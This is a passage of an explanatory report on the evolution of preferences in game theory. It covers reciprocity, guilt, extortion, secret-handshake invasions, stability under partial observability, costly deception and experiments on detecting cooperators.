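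To see which of the two selection favors, Berninghaus and colleagues have agents play a mixture of ultimatum games and dictator games. In a dictator game, the proposer divides the sum and the other player must accept the division. Each agent has a strength of reciprocity, ρ, from zero to some high maximum, and a concern for equality, e, between 0 and 1. An agent's ρ and e are the same in both games and both roles, and everyone can see them.

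In the ultimatum game, a reciprocal responder gets more from a selfish proposer. The smallest offer it is certain to accept is 29 percent of the sum if ρ is 1, 41 percent if ρ is 4 and 45 percent if ρ is 8. A higher ρ always brings a larger offer, so selection drives ρ to its maximum, and e has no effect.

In the dictator game, the receiver can't retaliate. A proposer gives something away only if e times ρ is more than 1, and what it gives is

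½ · (1 − 1/(eρ))

of the sum. It gets nothing in return, so selection removes every combination of e and ρ that leads to a gift.

An agent does as well as possible in both games if it has the highest possible ρ and an e small enough that ρe is at most 1. It offers nearly half to a partner that can reject the offer and nothing to a partner that can't. The proposer's own fairness plays no part in the larger offer, which is just enough to avoid rejection.

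The result changes if agents can't switch off their concern for equality. If e can't fall below 0.25, any ρ above 4 makes an agent give money away in dictator games. Unless ultimatum games make up more than about 89 percent of encounters, ρ settles at 4 and agents still give nothing in dictator games. Once ultimatum games exceed that share, the gains from a fierce reputation outweigh the cost of the gifts, so ρ climbs to its maximum and agents split the money almost evenly in both games. In this model, agents are generous to people who can't retaliate only because the same temperament earns them more in ultimatum games.

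### Conscience and the cost of checking

A willingness to punish unfair offers changes how money is divided but doesn't increase the total. In an ultimatum game over 10, an agent that plays both roles equally often averages 5 whether everyone offers 2 or everyone offers 5. In exchanges that require trust, however, a reciprocal preference can leave both sides richer.

In a sequential version of the report's running prisoner's dilemma, one agent moves first and the other replies after seeing its choice. A selfish second mover answers cooperation with defection, because defecting yields 5 instead of 3. The first mover expects this and defects, so each gets 1. If the second mover would feel guilty enough about cheating to forgo the extra 2, and the first mover knows this, both cooperate and each gets 3.

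When both players move at once, neither has an earlier choice to repay, but an agent can still respond to its partner's type. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020) lists a 2001 study of this form of reciprocity by Rajiv Sethi and E. Somanathan. Like the newcomers that valued mutual cooperation at 6, such an agent can cooperate with its own type and still defect against the selfish, which an unconditional altruist might not do.

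Frank's 1987 article starts with blushing as a sign that a stranger has a conscience. Blushing may give away a lie and embarrass the liar, but being known as a blusher is a great advantage in situations that call for trust. The sign is imperfect, since some honest people don't blush and some dishonest people do.

The sequential game gives a simple version of Frank's argument. Suppose 80 percent of honest agents blush and 20 percent of dishonest ones do. A first mover gets 3 from trusting an honest partner, 0 from trusting a dishonest one and 1 from refusing, so it should trust anyone whose chance of being honest is above one in three. If half the population is honest, a blusher is honest with probability 0.8 and a non-blusher with probability 0.2, so first movers trust only blushers. As second movers, honest agents then average 0.8·3 + 0.2·1 = 2.6, and dishonest ones average 0.2·5 + 0.8·1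 = 1.8.

As honesty spreads, even a partner who doesn't blush becomes a reasonable bet. Once two-thirds of the population is honest, a non-blusher is honest with probability one-third. Above that share, first movers trust everybody, and a dishonest agent gets 5 while an honest agent gets 3, so the honest share falls back to two-thirds.

The cost of inspection has the same effect. Suppose there is no free sign, but a first mover can pay 0.2 to find out for certain what its partner is like. If a share h of the population is honest, then

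- inspecting brings 3h + (1 − h) − 0.2
- trusting blindly brings 3h

Inspecting raises a first mover's net payoff only while more than 20 percent of the population is dishonest. If everyone inspects, honesty spreads because honest second movers get 3 and dishonest ones get 1, but if nobody does, the dishonest get 5 and dishonesty spreads. The honest share settles at 80 percent. First movers are then indifferent between inspecting and trusting, and if half of them inspect, a dishonest second mover averages ½·5 + ½·1 = 3, the same as an honest one.

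The gain from cheating therefore doesn't determine how many cheats there are. If the temptation payoff rose from 5 to 9, three-quarters of first movers would have to inspect instead of half, but the honest share would stay at 80 percent. Lowering the cost of inspection does raise the honest share, which would be 95 percent at a cost of 0.05. At a cost above two-thirds, nobody would inspect, and an honest agent would never do better than a dishonest one.

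Honesty also has trouble spreading here when it is rare. When fewer than 10 percent of agents are honest, checking a random partner is a net loss, so nobody trusts anybody and both types get a payoff of 1. According to Collins (2012), in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, Frank's answer is that the few honest people would make a great effort to find each other and then share the benefits of specialization and trade.

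Collins admires the theory, but it troubles him that emotions seem easy to fake. He also wonders whether cheats fail mainly because people find them out and stop dealing with them. In that case, reputation would explain much of what Frank attributes to visible emotion. Guilt would still have a role in Frank's account, because people tend to give too much weight to immediate rewards, and guilt makes cheating unpleasant at once, before their reputation suffers.

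The steady 80 percent also depends on first movers changing their minds about inspection faster than honesty spreads. Güth, Kliemt and Peleg (2000) let players' access to information evolve alongside their preferences in a game of trust. For some parameter values, the process has a single resting point at which every type is present, but a population needn't settle there. If inspecting were an inherited habit in the example above, inspection would keep declining for some time after the honest share passed 80 percent, cheats would multiply before inspection recovered, and the shares could cycle indefinitely.

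### Threats and extortion

The resentful responder's advantage doesn't depend on having a just complaint. Suppose a racketeer demands 5 from a shopkeeper and can wreck the shop, which would cost the shopkeeper 8 and the racketeer 1. A selfish racketeer wouldn't wreck the shop after a refusal, so a shopkeeper who knows the racketeer is selfish doesn't pay. But if the racketeer is known to enjoy revenge, the shopkeeper pays the 5 to avoid losing 8, and the racketeer doesn't have to carry out the threat.

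Hidden vindictiveness could start to spread here too, and in larger groups than hidden resentment of unfair offers could. By the same arithmetic as before, a lone wrecker does better than its neighbors if 8 > 1·(N − 1), which holds in any group of up to eight, even if nobody pays. The result depends on how much harm the punisher can do for each unit it loses itself, and an extortionist who loses little by carrying out a threat may have a better ratio than a victim who turns down an insulting offer.

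In the ultimatum game, selection also favors visible demands for more than half if the proposer can offer any whole number. A responder known to reject anything below 9 gets 9, while one known to insist on only 5 gets 5, so the greediest visible responder does best. The fair outcomes above depended on the options the modelers allowed. Huck and Oechssler's proposers can offer nothing better than an even split, and the reciprocal agents of Berninghaus and colleagues always accept half, however strong their feelings.

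When both sides can make demands, greedy players get nothing from each other, which limits how common they can become. According to *Coevolution of deception and preferences*, Tore Ellingsen found in 1997 that preferences for aggressive bargaining can survive in the Nash demand game. In this game, two players name their shares at the same time and get nothing if the shares add up to more than the total. Suppose some players always insist on 8 out of 10, while flexible players take 2 when they face an insistent player and 5 when they face each other. Two insistent players get nothing. If a share g of the population is insistent, insistent players average 8(1 − g) and flexible players average 5 − 3g. These averages are equal when g is 60 percent, and everyone then averages 3.2, compared with 5 if all players were flexible.

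## What survives when any preference can arise

Each result so far depends on the short list of preferences the modeler allowed. In the teamwork game, the list contained only degrees of altruism, and a degree of 1/3 was stable. Two such altruists each exert 0.75 and get 0.4688, although each would get 0.5 if both exerted 1. Suppose a newcomer has a preference that isn't on the list: it is indifferent among all outcomes. It is equally willing to exert any effort, so in one equilibrium it exerts 0.75 with residents and 1 with its own type. Its type spreads because it gets 0.4688 from residents, as they do from each other, and 0.5 from other newcomers.

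The spiteful fishers are no safer from newcomers. They get 15.63 each. Suppose newcomers fished just as hard as the residents when paired with one, but cut their effort to 3.33 when paired with each other. Two newcomers paired together would then get 16.67 each.

According to Tu and Juang (2018), in *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations*, the economist Larry Samuelson regarded the indirect evolutionary approach as incomplete because its models considered only a few preferences in special games, and their new results always relied on agents seeing each other's preferences perfectly. Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya addressed both complaints in *Evolution of Preferences* (2007) by allowing every possible preference over a game's outcomes and varying how well agents could see each other's preferences.

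In their model, pairs drawn at random from a very large population play a game with a finite number of actions. Each agent sees its partner's preferences with probability p, and otherwise knows only how common each type of preferences is in the population. Whether one agent sees its partner's preferences is independent of whether the other does, and neither knows whether its own have been seen.

Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya also changed the test of stability. For any preference, some other preference leads to the same behavior and therefore the same fitness, so no preference can beat every newcomer. Their test therefore allows newcomers to persist if they only match the residents' fitness. A population is stable if all its types have equal fitness and a few newcomers can neither do better than the residents nor greatly change how the residents behave. This test identifies the behavior that can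 last, and often several preferences can support it.

### The secret handshake

When p is 1, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that no other strategy would give two agents more fitness if both played it. The proof generalizes what the newcomers did in the teamwork game:

1. Residents play x with each other and get v each. If both partners played y, they would get a larger amount, V.
2. A small share ε of newcomers arrives, indifferent among all outcomes.
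3. When a newcomer meets a resident, it plays x. The resident's best reply to x is still x, so this is an equilibrium.
4. When two newcomers meet, they recognize each other and both play y. Neither has any reason to change, so this is an equilibrium too.
5. Residents get v from everyone, while newcomers average (1 − ε)v + εV, which is more.

Complete indifference only makes the proof easier. The newcomers that valued mutual cooperation at 6 invaded the defectors in the same way.

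Arthur Robson had introduced the idea in 1990 for agents with programmed strategies, in *Efficiency in evolutionary games*. His mutants carry a signal, the "secret handshake", that doesn't reduce their payoffs, and they act differently toward anyone else who carries it. They can move a population from a worse stable strategy to a better one, but in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma they achieve mutual cooperation only temporarily. Wiseman and Yilankaya consider a signal that does reduce payoffs in *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, and also find that such mutants can invade a population of defectors. Imitators can send the signal and then defect. But when p is 1, partners see the preferences themselves, so no one can fake them.

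The handshake shows how much the outcome depends on which preferences are allowed. In the hawk-dove game, two doves get 2 each and two hawks get −1 each, while a hawk that meets a dove gets 4 and the dove gets 0. Alger and Weibull describe a 1995 model by Abhijit Banerjee and Weibull that allowed only committed hawks, committed doves and selfish agents. Selfish agents back down when they see a hawk, so hawks can invade a selfish population. Hawks and selfish agents coexist when hawks make up 10/13 of the population, with each type averaging a payoff of 2/13, or about 0.15.

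Alger and Weibull conclude that stability may require selfish agents to coexist with bullies, but this holds only if no other preferences can arise. Newcomers that act like hawks toward everyone except each other would earn the same 2/13 against the residents and 2 against each other, so they would outearn both resident types.

A handshake spreads slowly at first. Among the defectors of the prisoner's dilemma, if newcomers make up one in a thousand of the population, they earn 1.002 on average, while the residents earn 1. A lone newcomer never meets its own type, so it has no advantage. If its preferences reduced its payoff by 0.01 per meeting, for instance because they are more complex, its type would shrink whenever it made up less than 0.5 percent of the population. By this argument, an inefficient outcome in a well-mixed population is always open to invasion, but the invasion could take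 a very long time.

### The one type that keeps cooperation stable

Efficiency is necessary for stability when p is 1, but it isn't always sufficient. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya proved that an efficient strategy is stable if it is also the only best reply to itself in terms of fitness. Newcomers then can't do better than the residents, whether they meet residents or each other. Selfish residents can play such a strategy too, so allowing every preference doesn't rule out selfishness.

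In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation is efficient, but defecting is the reply that brings the most fitness. Cooperation can last only if the residents' preferences lead them to respond to potential cheats in a way that makes cheating unprofitable.

Unconditional cooperators prefer to cooperate whatever their partner does, so a selfish newcomer gets 5 from each of them, while they get 3 from each other.

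The type that values mutual cooperation at 6 is more careful. It defects against a known defector, so a selfish newcomer gets only 1. But suppose a newcomer cooperates with probability q. The resident values cooperating with it at 6q and defecting at 5q + (1 − q), so it prefers to cooperate whenever q is above one-half. A newcomer known to cooperate 60 percent of the time gets

0.6·3 + 0.4·5 = 3.8

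from each resident. The residents know that it will cheat them in four meetings out of ten, and they still prefer to cooperate. The type that invaded a population of defectors can't defend the cooperation it brings.

Making the residents a little stricter doesn't solve the problem. Any agent that strictly prefers to cooperate with a partner who is certain to cooperate will also cooperate when there is some small chance that the partner will defect, and some newcomer will defect exactly that often. The resident must therefore be indifferent between cooperating and defecting when its partner is certain to cooperate. It must also strictly prefer to defect against a defector, or it might cooperate with one.

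Only one type meets both conditions. It is indifferent between cooperating and defecting when its partner is certain to cooperate, and it prefers to defect when there is any chance that its partner will defect. For example, it could want only its own fitness, except that guilt lowers the value it places on exploiting a cooperator from 5 to 3, just enough to remove the temptation.

A newcomer that always cooperates gets at most 3 from such a resident. If the newcomer might defect, the resident defects, and the newcomer gets at most 1. Two newcomers average at most 3 when they play each other, so no newcomer does better than the residents.

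This protection is fragile. Two residents could no longer cooperate at all if they felt slightly less guilt, and a newcomer could sometimes cheat them if they felt slightly more. Even with exactly the right amount, mutual defection is also an equilibrium between two residents, and each would be indifferent between exploiting the other and cooperating. The stability test assumes that residents keep treating each other as they did before newcomers arrived.

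Unconditional cooperators can also drift into the population, because they too get 3 from everyone as long as the residents choose to cooperate with them. If they reach a share c of the population, newcomers of the cautious type that exploit them but cooperate with everyone else average 3 + 2c.

The cautious type isn't an altruist. In this report's prisoner's dilemma, weak altruists always defect, and agents that give their partner's payoff more than two-thirds the weight of their own always cooperate. Those in between cooperate with defectors and defect against cooperators. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025) finds that cooperation can evolve in two-player, two-strategy games when agents know each other's degree of altruism. But in the prisoner's dilemma used here, no degree of altruism could keep cooperation stable if every other preference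 could also arise.

### Hidden preferences determine behavior, not motives

When p is 0, residents can't treat newcomers differently from other residents, and newcomers can't recognize their own kind. A stable outcome must then be a Nash equilibrium of the base game. Otherwise, a newcomer committed to a better reply would have higher fitness than the residents, and no one could respond to it specifically. In the prisoner's dilemma, everyone therefore ends up defecting.

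An inefficient outcome can last under these conditions. Alger and Weibull give the example of a coordination game in which two agents get 2 each if both choose a, 1 each if both choose b, and nothing if they choose differently. A population that plays b is stable when preferences are hidden, because an agent that tried a could not find others like itself and would almost always meet someone playing b and get nothing.

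Ely and Yilankaya (1997), in *Nash Equilibrium and the Evolution of Preferences*, showed that when preferences are hidden, the overall frequency of each action in the population must form a Nash equilibrium of the base game, even if no one's preferences match their fitness. In the hawk-dove game above, selfish agents in equilibrium would each play hawk with probability two-thirds. A population of two-thirds committed hawks and one-third committed doves produces the same frequencies although none of its members is selfish, and both types have an average fitness of 2/3.

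Many motives are similarly compatible with universal defection in the prisoner's dilemma. Selfish agents, mild altruists and spiteful agents all defect. So do the cautious cooperators and the agents that value mutual cooperation at 6, as long as they expect defection. They all get a payoff of 1, so selection doesn't favor any of them over the others.

Alger and Weibull claim only that selfish preferences that others cannot observe are stable against types that behave differently. In their coordination game, selfish residents who play strategy a earn the same as a newcomer who always plays a, so selfishness is neither stable nor unstable by their strict definition.

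Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001), in *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences*, make a stronger case for selfish motives. They study populations that split into subgroups to interact and assume that types with higher payoffs grow faster. When types are hidden and there are many subgroups, they find that selfish preferences are stable from any starting mix in a large set of environments. In essentially any standard environment, selfish preferences are stable if the population starts close enough to entirely selfish.

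Ok and Vega-Redondo suggest that this may explain why selfish preferences are so common. But this kind of selection removes only types that earn less, and a mild altruist that always defects earns as much as a selfish agent.

The surviving motives matter if conditions change. Suppose agents that value mutual cooperation at 6 have drifted to 20 percent of a population where everyone defects, so no one can tell them from the selfish agents by what they do. If preferences then become visible, these agents can cooperate with each other and average 0.2·3 + 0.8·1 = 1.4, while the selfish agents still get 1.

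### When agents sometimes see each other's preferences

Partial observability has very different effects in different games. The table shows a coordination game in which it helps. Each number is the fitness of the agent on the left.

| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays A | 6 | 0 |
| Agent plays B | 5 | 2 |

Both "everyone plays A" and "everyone plays B" are Nash equilibria, and A is efficient. Suppose all residents play B and get 2. Newcomers play A if they see that their partner is also a newcomer, and otherwise play B. They get 2 from every resident. When two newcomers meet, one of four things can happen:

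| Who recognizes the other | Probability | Fitness of the first newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Both | p² | 6 |
| Only the first | p(1 − p) | 0 |
| Only the second | p(1 − p) | 5 |
| Neither | (1 − p)² | 2 |

The first newcomer's average fitness in these meetings is

6p² + 5p(1 − p) + 2(1 − p)² = 2 + p + 3p²

Newcomers average more than 2 together for any p above 0, and they average 2.13 even if they recognize each other only one time in ten. The inefficient equilibrium is therefore stable when preferences are completely hidden but unstable if there is any chance of seeing them. The efficient equilibrium is stable at every p because A is the only best reply to itself.

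The handshake works at such low observability because failed attempts don't hurt the newcomers on average. When only one recognizes the other, they get 0 and 5, which is more in total than if both played B and got 2 each. In Alger and Weibull's coordination game, by contrast, both get 0 when an attempt fails. Newcomers that tried to switch from b to a would average 1 − 2p + 3p² with each other, which is more than the residents' 1 only if p is above two-thirds.

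In the running prisoner's dilemma example, a failed handshake again gives one player 0 and the other 5, while two defectors get 1 each. Newcomers that cooperate only when they recognize each other average 1 + 3p − p² when they meet. This is more than 1 for any p above 0, so mutual defection is also unstable. Tu and Juang give an example of a prisoner's dilemma with the same property.

But cooperation isn't stable either, for any p below 1. When p is below one-half, an ordinary defector is enough to break it. Even if every resident that recognizes the defector defects, the defector averages

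5(1 − p) + p = 5 − 4p

which is more than the 3 that residents get from each other.

At higher values of p, most residents recognize such a defector, but the cautious type that kept cooperation stable at p = 1 no longer does so. When a resident can't see its partner's preferences, it knows only that a share ε of the population defects. It values cooperating at 3(1 − ε) and defecting at 3(1 − ε) + ε, so it defects. However rare the newcomers are, residents stop cooperating with everyone they fail to recognize, including other residents. If p is 0.99, this happens in only one choice in a hundred at first. But residents that recognize each other also know that their partner may now defect, so they defect as well.

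A more tolerant type would keep cooperating despite a few defectors. But a newcomer that cooperates most of the time could then cheat it occasionally and earn more than 3, just as it could at p = 1. The residents need to tolerate a small risk of defection only from partners whose preferences they can't observe. They can't make this distinction, because their preferences depend only on the chance that a partner will defect, and that chance can be the same whether or not they observe the partner's preferences.

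Partial observability can therefore undermine an inefficient outcome, but an efficient outcome in which everyone takes the same action can last only if it is also a Nash equilibrium of the base game. The coordination game has an outcome that is both efficient and a Nash equilibrium, but the prisoner's dilemma doesn't, so with its standard payoffs neither universal cooperation nor universal defection is stable for any p between 0 and 1. Instead of fixing p, *Coevolution of deception and preferences* lets the ability to read and mislead partners evolve too, and finds that, with rare exceptions, only efficient outcomes can be stable.

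### Separate roles, and games with no stable outcome

Buyers and sellers, or employers and employees, never swap roles, so Tu and Juang model each role as its own population. When preferences are visible, a stable outcome must be Pareto-efficient, meaning no one could gain without someone else losing. But if preferences are even slightly less than fully observable, an outcome may be stable even though one side could gain without the other losing. Mutants who recognize each other could coordinate on the better outcome, but if only the buyers benefit, the sellers gain nothing to offset their losses when recognition fails.

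With two populations, a Pareto-efficient outcome is stable at every p if each side would lose fitness by changing its action alone. With three or more, newcomers in different populations can sometimes upset such an outcome by acting as if they had formed a coalition, although the model has none. Each joint move lowers the fitness of at least one newcomer in that match, but that newcomer can make up the loss in other matches.

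Even with one population and fully visible preferences, some games have no stable outcome. Suppose two agents each choose one of two jobs. The better job is worth 3 and the worse one 1, but both get nothing if they choose the same job. Two agents of the same type have no way to decide who should take the better job, so they do best when each chooses at random with equal chances. Each then earns ¼·3 + ¼·1 = 1 on average.

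If all residents share the same preferences, a handshake rules out any other way of playing. But agents choose at random only if they are indifferent between the jobs when their partner also chooses at random. So when a newcomer chooses at random, a resident can always take the worse job and lose nothing according to its own preferences. The newcomer then gets 3 half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 1.5, compared with the residents' 1.

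A mixture of types doesn't solve the problem. Any mixture that a handshake can't break either randomizes in the same way or consists of types that will all take the worse job when their partner is sure to take the better one. In the second case, a newcomer that always insists on the better job earns a payoff of 3 with every partner.

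## Imitators and deception

In the models so far, the modeler decides how often agents see each other's preferences. Some agents' preferences are hard to detect, but no agent tries to mislead others, even though a selfish agent that passes for an honest one can do better than an honest agent.

In the earlier version of Frank's argument, 20 percent of dishonest agents blushed, and first movers trusted anyone who did. A trusted agent gets 3 if it is honest and 5 if it is dishonest, while a dishonest agent that doesn't blush gets only 1. If agents can inherit or learn the habit of blushing, dishonest blushers will multiply. First movers trust blushers as long as more than a third of blushers are honest, so imitators can outnumber honest blushers by almost two to one before first movers stop trusting them. Honest agents then need a new sign, which dishonest agents can also copy.

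Imitators of a vengeful temper take longer to gain an advantage. As long as proposers offer 5 to every responder who looks resentful, imitators and truly resentful responders both get 5. But once imitators make up more than five-eighths of those who look resentful, proposers do better by offering 2. Imitators accept this offer, while truly resentful responders reject it and get nothing.

Samuelson (2001), in *Introduction to the Evolution of Preferences*, wrote that the indirect evolutionary approach could meet this challenge only if its models explained why preferences are observable instead of assuming that they are. In a 2004 talk, *Recent Developments in Evolution and Economics*, he argued that wherever a population's preferences differ from fitness, selection favors a hybrid that shows the outward signs of those preferences but wants only its own fitness. He said "all bets are off" once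 signals can also evolve.

Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The Evolutionary Foundations of Preferences*, applied the argument to facial expressions. "A tightening of the lips or flash of the eyes" may reveal a feeling, but evolution produced both the expression and its connection to the feeling. Many animals mimic others, and some people benefit from misleading others about what they want. Robson and Samuelson therefore consider the approach incomplete until a single model covers the evolution of preferences, signals and reactions to signals.

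This leaves open whether imitators would win. But anyone who explains honesty by its visibility also has to explain what keeps imitators out.

### What deception has to cost

Yuval Heller and Erik Mohlin offer a partial answer in *Coevolution of deception and preferences*, where selection acts on preferences and the ability to deceive at the same time. Each agent has a cognitive level as well as preferences. The lowest level doesn't reduce fitness, and each higher level reduces it more. Fitness could fall because a larger brain uses more energy, or because a person spends time learning to mislead people instead of learning something else.

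When two agents with different levels meet, the higher one has some chance of deceiving the lower one. If the deception succeeds, the deceiver sees its victim's preferences and can make the victim believe anything about what the deceiver will do. Otherwise, both agents see each other's preferences and play a Nash equilibrium, as two agents of the same level always do. A deceiver can't get its victim to do something that the victim wouldn't choose under any belief. In the prisoner's dilemma, no lie will make a selfish agent cooperate, so deception can harm only agents that are willing to cooperate.

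An agent that tricks a cooperator gets 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2. If the ability to deceive lowers an agent's payoff by k and works on the least sophisticated agents with probability q, it is worth having only if 2q is greater than k, or k/q is less than 2. Heller and Mohlin call the lowest available value of k/q the effective cost of deception. They prove that universal cooperation is stable if this cost is at least 2, and that no other outcome is stable in this game.

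For example, an ability that costs 0.5 and works one time in five has an effective cost of 2.5. Among cooperators, a deceiver would average 3 + 0.2·2 − 0.5 = 2.9, so its type would die out. If the same ability worked two times in five, the effective cost would be 1.25, and the deceiver would average 3.3 and spread.

When cooperation is stable, everyone has the lowest cognitive level and nobody deceives. If the ability to deceive reduces fitness too little to keep cooperation stable, the population never settles. Deceivers invade the cooperators, but a population of only deceivers isn't stable either. They can't fool each other, so they all lose fitness to a useless ability, and a newcomer without it can do better if the deceivers cooperate with the newcomer. Universal defection is also unstable, because agents of the same level recognize each other and can use a secret handshake to cooperate.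 Heller and Mohlin conjecture that such populations cycle endlessly between naive cooperation and periods in which deceivers and their victims coexist.

Imitators are harmless in games where nobody can gain by departing from the efficient outcome. In the earlier coordination game, two agents that both play A get 6 each, and neither could get more by lying. Playing A is therefore stable however little deception reduces the deceiver's payoff.

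Deceivers and victims can coexist permanently in some special games, such as rock-paper-scissors with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Suppose that deceivers always beat agents who haven't learned to deceive, that learning subtracts 1 from a deceiver's average payoff, and that nobody can learn a higher level of deception. Two deceivers choose at random when they meet, as do two non-deceivers, so each pair averages 0. If 90 percent of the population are deceivers, the others lose to nine partners in ten and average 0 against the rest, for an overall average of −0.9. Deceivers beat one partner in ten and average 0 against the rest, which gives them 0.1, or −0.9 after subtracting the 1 for learning. Everyone would average 0 if nobody had learned to deceive.

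These results, including how large a fitness penalty deception must carry for cooperation to survive, assume that agents of the same level see each other's preferences perfectly. If they sometimes fail to, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is unstable even when the penalty is large enough to rule out deception, just as cooperation was unstable in the previous section for any p below 1.

Cooperators can defend themselves better if their preferences can depend on the partner's type as well as on what the partner does. They can then all have a higher cognitive level and refuse to cooperate with anyone who lacks it. In the prisoner's dilemma, this works if the level reduces an agent's payoff by less than 2, the payoff difference between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and if deceiving agents of that level has an effective cost above 2. If the reduction is 0.5, everyone gets 2.5.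 An agent without the higher level would avoid the reduction but face defection and get 1.

### Signals that are hard to fake

A signal can also keep imitators out if sending it lowers their payoff by more than being trusted raises it. In the sequential prisoner's dilemma, being trusted raises an honest second mover's payoff from 1 to 3 and a dishonest one's from 1 to 5. A signal that earns trust therefore separates the two only if sending it lowers an honest agent's payoff by less than 2 and a dishonest agent's by more than 4. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, point out that such a difference may not last, because selection would favor any mutation that let defectors send the signal with as little loss as cooperators.

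In *Competitive Altruism, Mentalizing, and Signaling*, Hopkins (2014) shows that altruists who understand other agents' minds have a greater advantage over non-altruists when they can signal their type. This holds even though sending the signal directly reduces their payoff, provided it helps them find better partners. Hopkins also shows that understanding the other's mind raises both partners' payoffs in a long-term relationship.

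The length of a relationship affects who gains from sending a signal. Suppose the same two agents play the sequential game ten times. An honest second mover gets 30 if its partner trusts it and 10 if not, so it gains 20 from being trusted. A dishonest one that cheats in the first round gets 5, then 1 in each of the other nine rounds because its partner stops trusting it. Its total is 14, so it gains only 4 from being trusted. A signal that reduces either type's payoff by 10 is therefore worth sending only if the second mover is honest.

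A patient imitator could still send this signal. It would cooperate nine times, cheat in the last round and get 32. But its partner would get 27, not much less than the 30 it would get with an honest agent. An imitator has to cooperate for most of a long relationship to pass for a cooperator.

Behavior can serve as the signal in the teamwork game too. If a selfish agent could convince its partner that it was an altruist of degree 1/3, and then choose the effort that was best for itself, its payoff would be 0.4495, compared with 0.4463 for an altruist. But a partner that can observe effort would see 0.670 instead of 0.727 and would work less. To prevent this, the imitator has to work as hard as an altruist, so its payoff is no higher than an altruist's.

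This defense doesn't help in a single prisoner's dilemma, where the partner has already chosen by the time the behavior is visible. It also doesn't help proposers identify vengeful responders whom nobody has provoked. Past behavior toward others might provide the missing evidence, and a companion paper by Heller and Mohlin studies partners who judge each other by it. They suggest that a later model should allow deception to distort this evidence as well.

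Gamba (2011), in *On the Evolution of Preferences*, avoids the problem of imitation altogether, with a model in which altruism can spread although nobody sees anyone's preferences. Two players take turns to stop or continue:

| Where the game ends | First player gets | Second player gets |
|---|---|---|
| First player stops at once | 1 | 0 |
| Second player stops | 0 | 2 |
| First player stops at its second turn | 3 | 1 |
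| Nobody stops | 2 | 4 |

Altruists, who want the largest total payoff, never stop. Selfish players expect others to stop, so they stop at their first opportunity and never learn what would have happened if they had continued. If a share q of the population is altruistic and each agent is equally likely to play either role, altruists earn 3q on average and selfish players earn 0.5 + q. Altruists therefore spread once they make up more than a quarter of the population.

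The altruists succeed because of their rivals' ignorance. In a population of altruists, a selfish player who experimented would learn to continue as first player and stop at its second turn, earning 3, and to continue as second player, earning 4. It would average 3.5, while the altruists average 3. The result therefore depends on selfish players staying pessimistic without ever testing their beliefs.

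### Can people pick out cooperators?

In a classic test published in 1993, Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan had 99 students talk in groups of three for half an hour, knowing that they would then play a prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two. The students could make promises but didn't have to keep them. Mutual cooperation paid $2 each, mutual defection paid $1 each, and a player who defected against a cooperator got $3 while the cooperator got nothing. The students predicted each other's choices better than chance.

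In *We can see inside*, Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016) ran three further tests and reanalyzed data that Jeannette Brosig published in 2002. In all these experiments, players knew about the game before they talked, so would-be defectors had a reason to look cooperative. The analysis also corrected for the dependence between guesses made by, or about, the same person. It left out players who openly said they would defect, since their partners always believed them.

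Sparks and colleagues measured accuracy by an odds ratio, which is 1 when guesses are no better than chance. The last column below converts this ratio into the percentage of guesses that would be correct, assuming that half of all players cooperated and half of all guesses were "cooperate." Under these assumptions, chance would give 50 percent.

| Test | Players | Conversation | Odds ratio | Equivalent hit rate |
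|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brosig's data | 143 | Pairs, 10 minutes | 2.58 | 62% |
| First new test | 60 | Groups of 3 or 4, 25 minutes | 0.90 | 49% |
| Second new test | 84 | Groups of 3, 30 minutes | 2.19 | 60% |
| Third new test | 158 | Groups of 2 or 3, 10 to 20 minutes | 4.00 | 67% |

Sparks and colleagues pooled these four tests with the 1993 experiment and a 2012 experiment by Lawrence Reed and colleagues, and found an odds ratio of 2.19 (95 percent confidence interval 1.34 to 3.57). That is equivalent to a hit rate of 60 percent (54 to 65). The results varied more between tests than chance would explain. In the most successful test, players' decisions weren't kept secret, which may have changed how they behaved. Without that test, the pooled odds ratio is 1.99.

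It is less clear what the players were detecting. Two people who have just agreed to cooperate may each predict the other's choice correctly without learning anything about the other's character. Players who can spot an insincere promise would also guess correctly, but that ability would not help them where nobody has discussed the game.

Manson and colleagues removed this source of information by not announcing the game in advance. They had 105 students chat for ten minutes in same-sex groups of three strangers. The students learned only afterwards that each could keep $3 or give it to another member of the group, who would receive double. They chose to give in about two-thirds of the decisions. They guessed correctly how their partners had treated them in 109 of 206 cases (52.9 percent), compared with 108.1 (52.5 percent) expected by chance.

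These students guessed after making their own choices, and 87 percent of their guesses matched those choices, which may have hidden some ability to read others. But outsiders who watched the conversations on video did little better. Those who knew about the game in advance were right 51.8 percent of the time, against 50.3 percent by chance. Those who didn't know were right 55.7 percent of the time, against 51.4 percent by chance, a difference just short of statistical significance. Four gestures that an earlier study had linked to defection, such as crossing the arms and leaning back, did not predict it here.

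There were signs of successful imitation. After controlling for students' own choices, Manson and colleagues found that students expected more cooperation from partners who scored higher on a scale of callousness and manipulation. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* reports another experiment, in which players could refuse to play with someone. They more often rejected people who intended to cooperate than people who intended to defect, which surprised the researchers.

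### How much people can see

A rough calculation connects these hit rates to the models. If a guesser sees a partner's intention with probability p and otherwise guesses at random, and half of all partners cooperate, the hit rate is p + ½(1 − p). A hit rate of 60 percent then implies a p of about 0.2, and the range from 54 to 65 percent implies a p between about 0.07 and 0.3. After casual small talk, p seems close to zero. Even these figures may be too high for the models, because agents in the models see each other's lasting preferences, not just what they intend to do in one game.

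If p is 0.2, the resentful responder from the earlier example couldn't spread when rare, because proposers would have to recognize it more than 40 percent of the time. The altruist of degree 1/3 couldn't spread either, because it would have to be recognized 63 percent of the time. An altruist of degree 0.05 would have to be recognized only about 10 percent of the time, but such slight altruism is presumably much harder to detect than a plan to cooperate or defect.

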